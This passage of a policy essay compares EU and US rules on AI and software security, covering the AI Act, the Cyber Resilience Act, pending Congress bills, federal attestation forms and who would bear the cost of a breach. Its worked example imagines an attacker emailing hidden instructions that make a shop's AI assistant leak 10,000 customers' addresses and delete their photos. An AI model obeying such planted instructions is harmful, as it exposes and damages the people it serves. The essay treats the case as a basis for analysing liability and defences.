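Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act sets cybersecurity requirements for makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These systems must resist outsiders who try to change how they behave. Where appropriate, makers must include measures against poisoned training data, tampered models, inputs crafted to cause errors and other attacks specific to AI, which most general software rules leave out.

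Makers prove compliance through documentation and an assessment before sale, and violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15, which spares makers some duplicate paperwork.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them days earlier through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Since August 2025, makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to protect the model and the computers it runs on. Most ordinary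 business AI, including the shop's assistant, falls under neither duty.

### Bills in the US Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills to regulate the most advanced AI that were pending in Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, though a Senate draft reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would have.

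| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy | Adam Schiff | Lori Trahan |
| What a developer owes | Models that meet government safety standards | Government approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
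| Stage | Discussion draft | New Senate bill | Revised House bill |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs said the bill would include civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, and called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, so even if the president signed it in January 2027, most provisions wouldn't apply to developers until July 2028.

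Who does the testing matters because of the incentives that weakened the Common Criteria. The Institute for Security and Technology argued that because there are only about five leading AI companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. It also warned that a required government check is only as strong as the agency's staff and tools.

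Fines in existing and proposed US laws vary widely in their effect. California's SB 53, which requires leading AI developers to publish safety reports and disclose serious incidents, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Brookings. The maker in the worked example loses $3 million in each month of delay. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would have allowed up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). A single violation lasting three months could therefore lead to a fine of about $90 million.

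These bills mostly address catastrophic risks from the most capable models. Product liability proposals are closer to secure by design. Trahan has also drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Barnes & Thornburg describe a March 2026 draft that would let people sue developers for negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty, though it would also override state AI rules.

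The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, is the most detailed proposal. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that developers could face claims for defective design or failure to warn. A company that merely uses the AI system could ask the court to dismiss the case against it if the developer is available and solvent. That would move costs from the company using the system to its developer, much as CISA wanted. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, a foreign developer would have to name a US representative to receive lawsuits before offering its system in the US.

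Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a claim about design under this bill could rest on showing that a reasonable alternative design existed. This approach could work well for prompt injection, because a victim could point to CaMeL or a simple limit on refunds as the alternative. The maker would reply that such a design makes the agent less useful, and the court would have to weigh the added security against the lost usefulness.

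### The attestation form and federal purchasing

The US government buys a great deal of software, so it can ask suppliers for security without a new law regulating them. President Biden's Executive Order 14028 of May 2021 started this effort. Memos from the White House budget office in 2022 and 2023 then told agencies to obtain an attestation, a signed statement that a supplier had followed NIST's framework in developing its software. CISA wrote a common form for these statements and released it in 2024. A company's chief executive or an authorised employee uses the form to attest to practices such as protecting the systems where developers write code and checking the code for vulnerabilities.

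The form relied on the supplier's word. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that misrepresents its security, if it proves that the company knew the statement was false or ignored obvious signs that it was. A company that honestly followed the framework and still sold a vulnerable product would owe nothing under the Act.

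Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) traces what happened next:

- In January 2025, Biden's Executive Order 14144 directed CISA to check centrally whether the forms were complete, and told agencies to propose contract terms that would require them.
- In June 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14306 removed those additions. The White House accused the earlier order of micromanaging decisions that departments could make better themselves.
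- On 23 January 2026, the budget office withdrew both of its earlier memos. Agencies may still ask for the form or an SBOM but no longer have to ask for an attestation.

The new memo, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), criticised the old system for having "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". It tells each agency to assess suppliers' risks itself. A proposal to write the attestation into standard federal contracts has been open since 2023, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine doubts it will advance.

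The old rule covered AI products as software, but the form did not address their particular weaknesses. In January 2024, Spring and Stanley proposed adding NIST's requirements for generative AI to the form (*CISA Presentation for NIST Secure Software Development Workshop for Generative AI*, 2024). NIST did not finish the supplement containing those requirements until July, months after CISA released the form. An agency that wants the AI requirements today can write them into its own contracts.

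Purchasing rules add revenue to the left side of the decision rule. Suppose that federal contracts worth $7 million in profit depended on the three months of work. The maker that bears 20% of the harm would then gain $4 million + $7 million = $11 million by waiting, more than the $10 million it costs. If each agency sets its own requirements, a maker can sell to the agencies that ask for less, so less than $7 million in profit depends on the work.

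### One breach under EU and US rules

Suppose that in early 2028 an attacker emails the shop's assistant hidden instructions that make it send the attacker 10,000 customers' names and addresses and delete photos that 2,000 customers had stored for printing. Scammers use the addresses to cheat customers out of $1 million. Recovering the photos costs $100 per customer, or $200,000. Lost sales and the investigation cost the shop $650,000. The shop runs the software on its own server and pays the maker $200 a month under a contract that limits compensation to one year's fees, or $2,400.

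The amounts are invented, and local law could change the details, but the table shows who would probably pay.

| Loss | EU | US, under current law |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million from scams | The shop, and possibly the maker, under data protection law | Mostly the customers, unless they can prove that the shop was careless and get past the economic loss rule |
| $200,000 to recover photos | The maker, under the Product Liability Directive | Uncertain, because courts disagree about whether data is property |
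| $650,000 lost by the shop | The shop, except for $2,400 from the maker | The shop, except for $2,400 from the maker |

In the US, the maker might pay only the $2,400, about 0.1% of the $1.85 million total. In the EU, the directive would make it pay at least the cost of the photos as well, or about 11%. If a court also found that the maker had failed in its own duties under data protection law when handling the customers' data, it could have to pay for the scams too, raising its share to 65%.

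The EU maker could also face a fine under the Cyber Resilience Act if it had shipped the assistant with unsafe default settings. The fine would go to the state, but the breach of a mandatory requirement would help the customers who lost photos, because the court could presume a defect.

The supplier of the language model might also be liable, as the maker of a component. The customers would have to show that the model was less safe than people are entitled to expect, which is hard when every rival's model has the same weakness. They would have a stronger case against the assistant's maker, because it let a program that reads strangers' emails delete any customer's photos.

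The contract between the two companies would affect who ultimately bears the cost. The Future of Life Institute complains that leading AI developers use such contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that cannot test or repair the model. Its product liability model bill would void these terms. If legislators left them valid, a law could raise s for the assistant's maker while leaving it near zero for the company best able to improve the model.

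Some of the bills would give the shop's customers in the US more legal options. The AI LEAD Act would let them sue the maker over the assistant's design. The SAFE AI Act's liability for a model's unintended actions might apply to the model's developer, but lawyers would argue over whether an action that an attacker requested counts as unintended.

### Industry's objections and the replies

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body for about 375 companies, supported the aims of CISA's white paper but wanted broad principles rather than detailed mandates. SIIA (2024) argued that rigid requirements would lock in old protections while threats and technology changed, and it objected even to including memory-safe languages in a standard. The argument is somewhat persuasive for AI, because a rule written in 2024 might have specified defences against prompt injection that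 attackers have since learned to get round.

Broad rules can be hard to apply, however. Galvão and colleagues worked with a large European manufacturer to apply NIS2, an EU security law for operators of important services, and found that its legal language did not translate directly into engineering tasks. The company also had to choose among many overlapping frameworks. The Cyber Resilience Act is meant to avoid this problem by setting the required results in law and leaving the methods to technical standards, which experts can revise without new legislation. This approach works only if the standards are ready before the legal duties begin.

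Small firms worry about compliance because they lack the specialist staff that large regulated companies already have. OpenSSF accepted this but pointed out that small firms also tend to have less old code and can often adopt a safe default "without too much work". The Cyber Resilience Act exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, and the AI Act limits their fines to the lower of the two maximums. Broader exemptions would be risky, because an assistant made by a small company can leak as many addresses as one made by a large company.

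Open-source developers have a stronger claim to exemption, since they earn nothing from the companies that use their code. The 2023 US strategy and both new EU laws largely protect them. The Product Liability Directive excludes free software developed outside commercial activity, and the Cyber Resilience Act places lighter duties on foundations that support open-source projects and exempts them from fines. A company that sells a product containing the code remains responsible for it. This gives companies a reason to help volunteers fix flaws, although they are not required to contribute money.

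Some people who sell security share the complaint about box-ticking with those who have to comply. A security executive quoted in *SBOM Regs Rolled Back* praised the 2026 memo for moving away from a "checkbox-driven model". SIIA had also warned that companies often attest to protections they cannot guarantee, but unlike the budget office, it suggested that the government test software for vulnerabilities before buying it. The memo made the form optional without requiring any such test. It may not reduce the paperwork either, because each agency can now write its own form. Morrison Foerster (2026) expects more uncertainty for companies that sell to the government.

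Industry has often weakened proposals before they became law. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's SB 53 lost its liability provisions after technology companies lobbied. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October 2026. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought the company's business interests had prevailed. That is one journalist's reading, but companies that ask for regulation have an interest in how strict it is.

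The last objection to mandates is that they slow innovation, and they do delay some products, which hurts users as well as makers. But waiting costs a maker less when its rivals have to wait too. Much of the $3 million a month in the worked example is profit from customers who would choose a competitor in the meantime. If those customers account for three quarters of it, a rule that binds every maker cuts m to $750,000. Waiting three months then costs $1 million + 3 × $750,000, or $3.25 million. The maker that bears 20% of the harm avoids $4 million by waiting, so it would now choose to do the work even without a fine or a larger share of the harm.

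A maker that signs a voluntary pledge has no assurance that its rivals will also delay their launches. A law provides that assurance, but only among the companies it covers. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to everyone who sells covered products in the EU, including US and Chinese companies. It does not cover AI delivered purely as a cloud service, so the maker of such a service can still launch months before a rival whose customers install the software.
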